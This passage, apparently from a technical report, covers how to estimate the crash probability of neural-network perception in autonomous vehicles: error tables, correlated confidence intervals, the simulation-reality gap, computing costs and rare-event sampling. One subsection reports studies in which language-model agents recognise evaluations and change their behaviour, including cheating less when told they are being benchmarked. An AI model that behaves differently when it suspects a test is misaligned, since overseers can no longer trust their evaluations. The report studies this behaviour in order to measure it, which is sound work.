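The example with two kinds of obstacle can test tables with memory, because its true crash probability is known to be about 5%. The network misses 10% of first images and 53% of images that follow a miss, so a table with a memory of one image gives a crash probability of 0.1 × 0.526⁴, or about 0.8%. This is 770 times the figure for independent errors but less than a sixth of the true probability.

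A table based on the previous two images does better. After two misses, the chance of another is 95.3%, and the calculated crash probability is 4.6%. But if the car had 50 images instead of five, this table would give a probability of only 0.5% that the network misses all of them, when the true probability would still be 5%. A table based on a short history implies that the network eventually detects every obstacle, even one that is undetectable. Only a model with a state for the kind of obstacle would represent this correctly, and to build it the engineers would first have to know that there are two kinds.

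Analysts can look for signs that the table's memory is too short by comparing the lengths of the gaps in detection in the recordings with those the table produces. If the table predicts that the network misses all five images in 0.8% of approaches but the recordings show 5%, the memory is too short.

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted a model with memory to real sensor data. They ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes from nuScenes and compared its output with the labels. They divided the area around the car into zones by direction and distance, and the objects in each zone into four levels of visibility. For each combination of zone and visibility level, they estimated how likely the software was to detect an object it had just detected, and how likely it was to detect one it had just missed. They also modelled the error in the position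 of detected objects.

With so many combinations, some had few examples or none. The researchers therefore used a statistical method that pulls each zone's estimate towards those of its neighbours, more strongly where there are fewer data. This makes the model usable everywhere, but the estimates for a zone with no data come entirely from its neighbours.

They built one such model for a camera alone, one for a laser scanner alone and one for all the sensors together. Then they ran each 500 times in three simulated scenarios and counted how often the car came within one metre of an obstacle:

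| Sensors | Pedestrian steps out | Slow vehicle ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Laser scanner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All sensors | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but it did badly because it estimated the pedestrian's position so poorly that Apollo did not predict the collision. A model of detections alone would not have captured this cause. The combined scenario was less dangerous than the scenario with only the pedestrian, because Apollo drove more slowly with two possible obstacles.

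This kind of model reproduces only the errors its designers include. The one in *PEM* includes no false detections, so it cannot show the car braking for an object that isn't there. Its memory covers one step, and the labels are half a second apart. It also has no state for an object's colour or material, although Piazzoni and colleagues mention that laser scanners have trouble with dark surfaces. A dark car would be hard to detect throughout a run, much like the undetectable obstacles, but in the model the network would detect it after a few steps.

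Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the vehicle behaves with it as it would with the real sensors and perception software. They say that properly validating a model fitted to real recordings would require physical tests. Checking that the errors have the right size and distribution is easier but, in their view, arguably less effective. The example with two kinds of obstacle supports their caution, since a table can match the miss rate exactly and still mispredict crashes.

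### Are the confidence intervals too narrow?

The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that images are independent. Images from the same run share the obstacle, the weather and the light, so they provide less information than the same number of images from different runs. If each run supplies m images and misses on any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated miss rate is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The interval should be wider by about the square root of that factor.

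Suppose engineers collect 2,000 images from 400 approaches, with the two kinds of obstacle described above. The correlation between two images from one approach is about 0.47, so the variance is 2.9 times as large as it would be if the images were independent. The interval should therefore be 1.7 times as wide, running from roughly 7.7% to 12.3% instead of 8.7% to 11.4%. In the CARLA data set of Cleaveland and colleagues, each run supplied about nine images to a five-metre bin, so the intervals could be up to three times too narrow.

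Two studies of video data outside safety analysis found effects of this size. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals calculated as if video frames were independent were a third to a sixth as wide as they should have been. They were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so only 25% to 54% of the time. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) evaluates models that predict what happens next in a video. Its 27,000 trials came from only 704 videos, and accounting for this made some intervals up to 2.12 times as wide.

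The second study used a cluster bootstrap, which draws videos at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as in the original data. It keeps all the trials from each video together, recalculates the result, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Engineers could do the same with whole runs. But the method is approximate, and intervals corrected for grouping can miss the true value too often when there are few groups. In one setting with few labelled groups, the corrected intervals in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* contained the true value only 88% of the time.

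A simpler and sound alternative is to pick one image at random from each run and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval from those images. This discards most of the images, but the remaining ones are independent if the runs are. Whether the runs are independent depends on how the engineers collected them, and 500 runs that all approach the same parked car provide evidence about only one obstacle.

Correcting the interval for the average miss rate does not correct the crash probability, because the model still assumes that misses are independent. The wider interval for the 2,000 images has an upper limit of 12.3%. At that rate, five independent misses give a crash probability of about 0.00003, while the true value is 0.05.

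The engineers could get a much closer estimate from the same data by counting approaches instead of images. If the network missed all five images in 20 of the 400 approaches, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 3.1% to 7.6%. This works for the braking car because it doesn't react until the first detection, so until then a recorded approach at the same speed shows exactly what the car would see. TaxiNet's first wrong estimate turns the plane, so the next picture is taken from a position that isn't in a recording of a correctly steered plane. Engineers have to let the network steer to count whole runs of that system.

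## What does running the real network leave unproven?

Engineers usually test the network in a simulator, because failures on a real road or taxiway are dangerous. The trained network is real, but the simulator generates every image it receives, sets the weather and traffic, and computes the vehicle's motion. The confidence interval therefore applies to the simulated system. A claim about the real system also depends on whether the network makes the same errors on simulated sensor data as on real data, whether the simulated vehicle moves like the real one, and whether the simulated runs contain the same mix of conditions as real use.

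*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the "reality gap", the differences between a simulation and the reality it represents. A simulator that is easier than the road gives false confidence, while a harder one leads engineers to spend time on failures that never happen on the road. Only 61 of the studies report measurements for more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. So researchers often know that they have made the images more realistic, but not whether this changes the result of a safety test.

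A small difference between rendered and real images can change the estimated crash probability a lot. Suppose the braking car's network misses 10% of real images but only 5% of rendered ones, perhaps because the rendered images contain less noise. If misses are independent, the crash probability in the simulator is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million, when the true probability is one in 100,000. More simulated runs would narrow the interval around the simulator's figure without correcting it.

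### Failures in a simulator and on a real track

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares failures directly, using a small self-driving car on indoor tracks a few metres across and a simulated copy of the car and rooms. One of the two driving systems tested uses a neural network to turn camera images straight into driving commands. The other groups points from a depth sensor to find obstacles, then plans a path around them, so its perception does not use a neural network.

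The researchers ran each system in four ways: entirely in simulation, with the real car responding to simulated sensor data, with the real car responding to real sensor data that had virtual objects added, and entirely in reality. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

Neither system failed on an easy course, and the depth-sensor system never failed in a second room. These are the other results:

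| Driving system and course | All real | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The same camera network did much worse in simulation than in reality on one course and much better on the other. Engineers therefore can't correct simulated failure rates by multiplying them all by a fixed safety factor.

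On the harder course, the camera network failed every time it received simulated images, even when it was steering a real car, so the problem was the images rather than the simulated motion. The network had learned only from real images recorded in that same room, so the simulated ones were probably unfamiliar to it. In the second room, the real background was unfamiliar. The researchers think the simulator's unchanging scenery hid this difficulty.

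There were few runs. If simulated and real runs were equally likely to fail, a split as uneven as the 5 to 0 on the harder course would occur about 0.8% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation there. The same probability is about 8% for the depth-sensor system and 10% for the second room. The repeated runs also used the same few obstacle positions, so they are not enough to estimate the size of the gap in general.

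A matching failure rate can also hide differences in where the car fails. When the real car received simulated depth data, it failed twice in eight runs, which is closer to reality than no failures. But it hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place than in the real runs. An engineer who used those runs to find the fault would have looked in the wrong part of the track.

The runs with virtual objects matched reality best, but the real car still has to drive, so they take as long as real runs and need a real track.

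### Simulators built from recordings

Newer simulators reconstruct a scene from recordings of real drives instead of drawing it from hand-made 3D models. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. The simulator can then draw the scene from positions the camera never visited, which closed-loop testing requires once the car leaves the recorded path.

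*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) tests such a simulator on 50 recorded clips in which a car follows another vehicle or another vehicle cuts in. The clips average 110 metres for following and 180 metres for cut-ins. For each clip, the researchers measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real car's path. The baseline used the perception results from the real drive, while the other version ran the car's perception software on the reconstructed scene. Both versions simulated traffic and vehicle motion in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of the simulated sensors. The researchers concluded that the drift was small enough for engineers to use the reconstructed scenes.

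Average drift is a weak test of safety, though. A simulator could reproduce 50 ordinary drives closely and still leave out the glare or unusual obstacle that makes the network fail once in 1,000 approaches. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports that practitioners still struggle to reproduce materials, reflections and deformation with these methods. Its participants also said a simulator can be good enough for testing a planner or controller but unsuitable for testing perception.

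### Error rates from real images

Engineers can measure an error-rate table on real images without using simulated ones. Watson and colleagues consider this an advantage because realistic sensors are hard to model, especially in changing conditions. For example, the tables that Badithela and Piazzoni built from nuScenes describe errors on real sensor recordings.

The advantage disappears if the images for the table come from a simulator. Cleaveland and colleagues measured their detection rates in CARLA and checked them against runs in CARLA. Their model could match those runs perfectly and still be wrong about a real Prius, because the model and the runs both relied on the same artificial images.

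With a table of error probabilities measured on real images, the model still needs equations for the vehicle's motion, and engineers still have to decide how often each condition occurs. The table also omits how errors depend on each other, which a simulated run preserves. Unless engineers can let the network steer a real vehicle, they have to choose between measuring errors on real images and observing the full sequence of errors on artificial ones.

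### How the vehicle moves

Lambertenghi and colleagues also sent identical commands to the small car and its simulated copy. At the same throttle, the simulated car travelled about 30% farther. Its turning radius was about 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. The researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated only on right turns.

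The errors in motion hardly affected safety in the tests. When given the true positions of the obstacles, the depth-sensor system completed all eight runs on the harder course, both in simulation and in reality. The gap between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. Perception therefore caused the four real failures, which did not appear in simulation because the simulated depth data were too clean. The errors in motion probably mattered little because the controller keeps measuring the car's position and correcting its course.

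A controller can't correct for brakes that are weaker than expected if it is already braking as hard as it can. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it slows by 8 metres per second every second, and about 28.6 metres if it slows by only 7. Suppose the simulator uses 8, the real figure is 7, and the car takes 11 images per second. The real car covers the extra 3.6 metres in about the time it takes to record two images, so it has to detect the obstacle two images sooner. The five-image car then has only three chances to detect it, and if misses are independent, its crash probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, even though the network and the images are the same.

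### The mix of conditions

Even a perfect simulator gives the wrong failure probability if it runs the wrong mix of conditions, such as too few foggy approaches. In the CARLA study by Barbier and colleagues, experts had to set the boundary of the analysis. Any situation outside such a boundary gets zero probability in the result, however often it occurs on the road.

The overall failure probability is a weighted average:

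P(failure) = sum of wᵢ × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of failure under condition i, and wᵢ is the share of real runs under that condition. Simulation provides the pᵢ, but the wᵢ must come from other sources, such as driving records or weather data.

If engineers record the condition of every run, they can change the weights later without running anything again. Suppose 8 of 8,000 simulated approaches in clear weather fail, and 100 of 2,000 in fog. To get 95% confidence overall, the engineers can calculate an upper limit for each kind of weather with a 2.5% chance of error. The Clopper-Pearson limits are about 0.2% for clear weather and 6% for fog. They can then combine these limits with whatever they know about the weather:

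| What the engineers know about fog | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| It occurs in 2% of approaches | 0.3% |
| It occurs in at most 10% of approaches | 0.8% |
| Nothing | 6% |

In the last row, the engineers treat the weather as a choice without a probability and use the worst case.

Reweighting works only for conditions that the engineers simulated and recorded. If the foggy runs contain no dark cars, reweighting cannot add them. The behaviour of other road users is even harder to reweight, because they react to the car being tested. In the 2026 survey of the reality gap, 50 of the 235 studies are about making simulated traffic realistic, for example by calibrating it against measurements of real traffic.

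### Choices without probabilities

Sometimes nobody knows how likely each lighting condition is. Watson and colleagues object that statistical model checking is "not suitable for models that include nondeterminism", so its results aren't comparable with their bounds for light that changes in an unknown order. If a simulator picked bright or dark at random, as PRISM does with nondeterministic choices, the estimated failure probability could be well below that for the worst order.

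The objection is weaker when there are few possibilities. Two stretches of taxiway, each bright or dark, have four possible patterns. Engineers can simulate all four, divide δ by four and report the highest of the upper limits, which is a valid bound for every pattern. Ten stretches have 1,024 patterns, and simulating them all is laborious but possible. But if the light can change at each of 20 steps and can depend on which of TaxiNet's 15 combinations of offset and heading the plane is in, there are 2³⁰⁰ ways to set the light, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to simulate one by one. A probabilistic model checker avoids simulating them by working backwards through the model and picking the worst choice in each state at each step.

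The objection also doesn't apply to the system's own choices if a trained policy makes them. Only the environment's choices then remain open.

For those, engineers can use lightweight strategy sampling. A strategy is a rule that settles every open choice. Storing one normally takes a table with an entry for every state, which is impossible for very large models. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, describe how a single 32-bit number can replace the table:

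1. The computer draws a number at random to identify the strategy.
2. When a run reaches a state with k options, the computer joins this number to the description of the state and puts the result through a hash function, which scrambles it into another number.
3. It divides the scrambled number by k, and the remainder determines which option it takes. The same strategy therefore always makes the same choice in the same state.
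4. It simulates many runs under this strategy, estimates the probability of failure, and starts again with a new strategy.

Engineers looking for the most dangerous strategy would keep the one with the highest estimated failure probability. Because they estimate a probability for each strategy they try, they have to divide δ among them.

The search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability. If, after this correction, the worst of 1,000 strategies fails with a probability of at least 8%, the true worst case is also at least 8%, which disproves a claim of 5%. But if all 1,000 strategies fail in less than 2% of runs, the engineers cannot claim that the worst case is below 2%, because they may have missed a more dangerous strategy. D'Argenio and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the approach. To rule out a missed strategy, engineers would have to know how likely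 they were to draw the worst one, and finding that out is essentially as hard as solving the original problem.

Drawing 1,000 strategies at random gives some information about how common dangerous ones are. If more than 0.3% of all strategies were worse than the worst one found, the draws would have had at least a 95% chance of including one of them (the chance of missing them all is at most 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%). But strategies that cause a crash may be rarer than that. If a crash requires one particular choice out of two in each of 20 states, only about one strategy in a million causes it, and 1,000 draws have about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

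The one-sided bound is more useful when the designers make the choices. If they are looking for a good way to schedule a robot's tasks and the search finds one that succeeds in at least 95% of runs, they can use it even if a better one exists. A safety claim about an unknown environment needs the opposite bound.

D'Argenio and colleagues tested their method on formal models, some of them too large for Storm to analyse. In a driving simulator, however, the exact position of a car almost never repeats. The hash function would give unrelated choices for positions a millimetre apart, so another driver following such a strategy would brake and accelerate almost at random. Engineers could instead give the hash function a rough description of the state, such as the distance to the nearest ten metres. The strategies would then be more realistic, but the search would miss any behaviour that depends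 on finer detail.

### Networks that recognise a test

A language model that works as an agent is also part of a closed loop, since its commands change what it reads next. Unlike an obstacle detector, it may recognise that it is in a test. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, the failure rate in simulated runs may not apply to real use, and more runs with the same clues that it is being tested won't correct that rate. But recognising a test does not by itself show that the model behaved differently.

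In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found signs inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

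Experiments that vary what the model is told give mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. In this quick test, which peralice calls tentative, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models in their OpenAI study doing worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

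## What does each approach cost?

Testing with the network in the loop mostly takes computing time, and engineers have to repeat the tests after most changes to the system. An error-rate model takes more work before the first result, because someone has to collect labelled images and write the model, but later results usually take little work.

### Simulation time

For runs with the network in the loop, the computing time is roughly

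time = n × T × (r + i)

Here n is the number of runs, T the number of steps in each run, r the time to render the sensor data for one step, and i the time the network takes to process that data (inference).

Suppose a more realistic version of the braking car gets ten images per second for five seconds, so T is 50. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that a driving network took a median of 42 milliseconds per frame on one graphics card. In *FlowSim*, Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026) measured 0.13 seconds per step for a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings. At these speeds, a run takes 50 × (0.042 + 0.13) = 8.6 seconds, and the 18,445 runs that Hoeffding's formula requires for an error of one percentage point would take about 44 hours. Because the runs are independent, 100 machines could finish them in under half an hour, though the total computing time would be the same.

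This figure depends heavily on the simulator. A second reconstruction method that Wu and colleagues tested took 0.45 seconds per step, which would raise the total to about five days. A video-generation model took 92 seconds to produce the images for a moment half a second ahead. At that rate, one five-second run would take about 15 minutes, and 18,445 runs would take more than six months.

Simpler images are much faster to draw. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes and simulates 50,000 vehicle steps per second on one graphics card. When large driving networks were trained in it, the networks took more of the time than the rendering did. But a network trained on camera images has not been trained on images of boxes, so its failure rate in such a simulator is weak evidence of its failure rate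 on the road. Rowe and colleagues train their network in the simulator and then adapt it to real images.

FlowSim avoids rendering images. A driving network first turns images into an internal description of the scene, then plans a path from that description. FlowSim predicts the next internal description directly from the previous one and the positions of the road users, which takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. The resulting paths differed from those planned from real images by about half a metre on average. However, FlowSim skips the part of the network that processes images, where many missed obstacles would originate. Engineers also have to train a new simulator for each driving network.

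The formula leaves out some computing time, such as the time needed to set up each run and calculate how objects move. In a robot benchmark described in *RoboScope Kit* (2026), rendering two cameras took only 3% of the running time. Waiting for the network took 4.2%, less than setting up the scenes. The network took 55 milliseconds to respond, but each response contained commands for 16 steps, which works out to about 3.4 milliseconds per step.

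The design of the simulation software also affects how fast it runs. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two traffic simulators running the same rule-based driver in the same 100 scenarios, and one was about 15 times as fast as the other.

Long runs take a lot of computing time even in an efficient simulator. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a household robot simulation that runs at about 0.86 times real time on one graphics card, including start-up. If each task took the robot five minutes, 18,445 runs would take 74 days.

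Engineers can also replace closed-loop runs with a test that makes fewer calls to the driving software. An eight-second run at ten steps per second requires 80 calls, while the test in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) needs about a sixth as many. Its scores correlate strongly with closed-loop scores across many driving systems, which makes it useful for ranking the systems, but this correlation doesn't give a valid limit on the probability of a crash.

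### A language model in the loop

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, measured how much a large network adds to the cost of statistical model checking. They started with the Schelling model, a classic simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Red and blue agents live on a grid. An agent is happy if enough of its neighbours are its own colour, and otherwise it moves to a random empty cell. Their grid had 400 cells, about 320 of them occupied, and an agent needed at least 70% of its neighbours to be its own colour.

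The researchers replaced one step in one agent's decision with a language model. Agents normally read their neighbours' groups directly, but this agent received a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" (blue) or "Fire is beautiful" (red). For each sentence, the language model had to call one of two small programs, which added one to the count of similar or different neighbours. The original rules then used these counts to decide whether the agent was happy and whether it moved.

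They first tested four sizes of the language model Qwen3.5 on single messages and on a group of three neighbours. Each model made three attempts at each test as a blue agent and three as a red agent, unless it got stuck:

| Model size (parameters) | "I like blue. I do not like red." | "The sky is beautiful. The fire is not." | "The sky is beautiful." | Three neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | Got stuck as red | Wrong as red | Wrong as both | Too few calls as red |
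| 2 billion | Correct | Wrong as red | Correct | Got stuck as both |
| 4 billion | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 9 billion | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The two smaller models were therefore unusable, even though the task was only to sort sentences into two groups. A model that gets stuck is a particular problem for statistical model checking, because the run never ends and so can't count as a pass or a failure. Discarding such runs would bias the estimate. Of the two models that passed, Blando and colleagues judged the 4-billion-parameter one better for the full simulation because it was faster.

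They then estimated the share of happy agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% confidence intervals at most ten percentage points wide. Twenty runs were enough both with and without the language model, because the results varied little between runs. In both versions, the share of happy agents rose from about 65% to nearly 100%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant at any step.

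The 20 runs took about 2 seconds with the original rules. Using a language model for one of the 320 agents increased that to 8,917 seconds, or almost two and a half hours, which is more than 4,000 times as long. Each run made 61 calls to the model, and each call took about 7.3 seconds.

The experiment is much better evidence about cost than about behaviour. The language-model agent makes up about 0.3% of the population, so even if it had always been wrong, its own happiness could have changed the result by only about 0.3 percentage points. A test with intervals up to ten points wide would probably have missed a change that small.

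Twenty runs are also far too few for most safety claims. On the same machine, 18,445 runs would take about 31 minutes with the original rules and 95 days with the language model. The Clopper-Pearson interval needs only 9,701 runs for the same precision, but those would still take about 50 days with the language model.

In this example, the researchers could avoid most of the computing time. The agent has at most eight neighbours, each of which sends one of two sentences, so there are only 1,022 possible requests for the two groups together. The language model could answer all of them in about two hours. If it always gave the same answer to the same request, the researchers could store the answers and complete the 18,445 runs in about half an hour more. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so engineers can't store an answer for every image.

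### Data, modelling and solving

The cost of an error-rate model is roughly

cost = N × (ℓ + i) + m + q × s

N is the number of images, ℓ is the effort needed to collect and label one, and i is again the time the network takes to process it. Modelling takes effort m. The engineers then ask q questions, such as how likely a crash is with each of several controllers, and solving the model takes time s for each question.

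The network affects the computing time only through i, and it runs once per image. A network that takes 42 milliseconds per image would process all 11,108 of Boeing's images in under eight minutes. The 18,445 simulated runs of the braking car would require it to process 922,250 images. The size of the error table depends on the number of possible outputs, not the number of weights, so Păsăreanu and colleagues could have used a much larger network than TaxiNet without making the model slower to solve.

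Labels are often the most expensive part. For real images, someone has to measure the vehicle's true position or mark each object by hand. A simulator supplies labels automatically, but only for simulated images. Cleaveland and colleagues collected labelled images in the CARLA simulator over 500 runs of about 35 seconds of driving each, nearly five hours in total.

The 500 runs with the network in the loop, used to check the model, were much shorter. If each lasted about five seconds, they add up to around 40 minutes of driving. So direct simulation needed much less simulated driving than the error-rate model to answer one question about one controller. The error-rate model needs less when engineers use the same data to answer many questions.

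Engineers must also decide how to divide the states into classes, and write rules for the controller and the vehicle's motion. The TaxiNet model takes about 125 lines of code, but only because it reduces a taxiing plane to five positions and three headings. A more realistic model takes more work, which a faster computer doesn't reduce.

The solving time depends mainly on the number of states and possible moves. TaxiNet's model has 15 safe combinations of offset and heading, with at most three moves from each, one for each command. As expected for a model this small, PRISM takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps (29 movements of the plane), because the calculation requires only about 1,300 multiplications, not counting the program's bookkeeping.

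The number of states grows quickly as engineers add detail. If they divide each variable into ten classes, two variables give 100 states and six give a million. Halving the width of every class doubles the number of states with one variable but multiplies it by 64 with six. Smaller classes also need more images. *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems (extended version)* (2025), a study of communication networks inside computer chips, mainly uses sampling because of this growth in states.

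Calculating confidence intervals can be hard even for a small model. In two hours, the program FACT could not analyze more than 4 steps of TaxiNet's model. Engineers may therefore be unable to calculate the intervals a safety claim needs, even when single probabilities are quick to compute.

Engineers can save time by storing results for parts of a longer journey, as Watson and colleagues did for bright and dark stretches of taxiway. Calculating these results for both conditions took about 80 seconds in total on a laptop, and combining them for a particular journey then took almost no time. When they used PRISM to solve a whole journey at once, a journey of two bright stretches took 7 seconds and one of 64 took 482 seconds. Solving the whole journey at once is faster for one short trip, but storing results is faster for long journeys or for comparing many journeys.

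### Reusing runs of short road segments

Pomalapally and colleagues reuse results in a similar way while keeping the trained network in the loop. They simulate short road segments separately, then combine the runs to estimate what would happen on a longer route. For a straight road followed by an intersection, the method works like this:

1. The computer simulates many runs on each segment and stores them.
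2. A checking program keeps track of the part of the past that matters for the property. For the rule against crawling for more than three steps in a row, it counts the latest consecutive slow steps.
3. From the straight-road runs, the computer estimates how often the car reaches the end with each count.
4. It checks the intersection runs starting from each of these counts, so that a car that was already crawling when it left the straight road has fewer slow steps left.
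5. It gives each intersection run a weight, because the car may enter the intersection differently when it comes from the straight road. The weight is how often the car leaves the straight road in that run's starting state, divided by how often the stored intersection runs start in that state.

For example, suppose half the stored intersection runs start slowly and half start fast, and the car obeys the rule in 90% of the slow ones and 60% of the fast ones. The unweighted average is 75%. If 80% of cars leave the straight road fast, the fast runs get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the slow runs get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 90% = 66%.

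The method assumes that the controller reacts only to the current state, and that the stored runs start in all the states in which the car might arrive. If the car arrives faster than any stored run starts, weighting can't make up for the missing runs. The weights are also estimates, so the exact confidence intervals for ordinary runs don't apply to the combined result.

Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller on seven routes and four properties, for 28 combinations. They first compared estimates from 1,000 runs of each segment with those from 1,000 runs of each complete route. The largest difference was 11.6 percentage points, for a property that requires the car to steer hard for three steps in a row at some point. The segments gave a probability of 42.6%, and the complete runs gave 31.0%. Sampling error with 1,000 complete runs is only about three percentage points,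 so it does not explain the gap. They attribute the gap to differences between how the car arrives at a segment and how the stored runs start.

Each method then ran for 15 minutes. The segment method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as the complete-route method, though its runs were shorter. Its estimates differed by an average of 0.029 from those it produced with 1,000 runs per segment. For complete routes, the average difference from the estimates with 1,000 runs was 0.039.

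The comparison between 0.029 and 0.039 is misleading, because each method has its own reference. If the segment method is biased, its estimates can settle quickly on a wrong value. Complete runs provide a better reference for both methods, since they need no weights. Using the published estimates, the average differences from the results of 1,000 complete runs are:

| Combinations of route and property | Segments, 15 minutes | Complete routes, 15 minutes |
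|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 20 with a fixed order of segments | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| 8 with randomly chosen or ordered segments | 0.040 | 0.089 |

Overall, the methods were equally accurate by this measure. Complete runs did better on the fixed routes, where the computer finished between 460 and 2,347 of them in 15 minutes. The segment method did better on the random routes, where each complete run was so slow that the computer finished only 20 to 49. For one property on a random route, 20 complete runs gave a probability of 60% and the segment method gave 29.6%. The estimate from 1,000 runs was 32.5%.

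The segment method also used more computing time in this test, because each of the four segment types had its own 15 minutes. When the researchers divided 15 minutes in total among the four types, the average difference from each method's own reference was 0.038 for segments and 0.039 for complete routes, so the advantage disappeared.

The remaining advantage is that engineers can reuse segment runs for many routes. Four types of segment can form 1,024 routes of five segments. At 15 minutes per route, simulating all of them would take 256 hours of computing time, while simulating each of the four segment types for 15 minutes takes one hour in total. The errors from poorly matched starting states would remain, so engineers should simulate some complete routes as a check.

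### What has to be repeated after a change?

Developers rarely test a system only once. Suppose they want to test ten versions of the braking car's network with each of three controllers, for a total of 30 systems. At 44 hours per system, running the network in the loop would take about 55 days on one machine. With an error-rate model, they could run each network on the same labelled images and then solve the model 30 times. For a data set as large as Boeing's and a model as small as TaxiNet's, the computing would take less than an hour and a half.

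Testing a new property takes little extra work with either approach. Pomalapally and colleagues were able to check all four of their properties on the same runs because the runs recorded the car's speed and steering at every step.

| What changes | Network in the loop | Error-rate model |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Simulate all the runs again | Run the new network on the same labelled images, update the table and solve again |
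| The controller | Simulate all the runs again | Change the controller's rules and solve again; collect more images if the vehicle now reaches positions that the old ones rarely cover |
| The brakes or tyres | Simulate all the runs again | Change the rules for the vehicle's motion and solve again; collect new images if the change affects what the camera sees |
| The property | Check the stored runs again; simulate new ones if the old ones ended too early or lack the necessary data | Solve again; add states if the property depends on something the model leaves out |
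| How often a known condition occurs | Reweight the stored results | Reweight the results for each condition |
| A new condition, such as snow | Simulate runs in snow | Collect and label images in snow, make a new table and solve again |
| The order of known road segments | Simulate the new route, or combine stored runs of its segments | Combine the stored results for its segments |

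## Can either approach show that failures are very rare?

Both approaches have too little evidence when failures are very rare. With the network in the loop, engineers may need millions of runs to see one failure. An error-rate model can produce a probability of one in a billion in a fraction of a second, but that figure depends on assumptions that nobody can test with a few thousand images.

### Runs without a failure

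Suppose engineers simulate n independent runs and none of them fails. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p if this chance is at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so the number of runs needed is

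n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit for zero failures. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. At 8.6 seconds per run, the speed estimated earlier for the braking car, one machine would need a month for the first and almost ten months for the second.

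To pass such a test reliably, a system also has to be much safer than claimed. If the true failure probability is just under one in a million, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 3 million runs fails. Even if it is one in ten million, that chance is 26%. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs instead of 3 million.

Estimating a small probability takes far more runs than putting a limit on it. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) calculate in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that estimating a probability of one in a million with a typical error of 1% would take 10 billion runs.

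### Importance sampling

Engineers can use importance sampling to get more failures from the same number of runs. They make dangerous events more common in the simulation, then correct for the change by weighting each run by its probability under the real conditions divided by its probability in the altered simulation. To estimate the failure probability, they add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs.

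If misses are independent, simulating the five-image car with a miss rate of 80% instead of 10% makes it crash in 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, of runs. Five misses in a row are (0.1/0.8)⁵ = 1/32,768 times as likely at the real miss rate, so each crash gets that weight. If 328 of 1,000 runs crash, the estimated crash probability is 328/1,000 × 1/32,768, or about 0.00001, with a standard error of about 4.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 49 million runs to be as precise.

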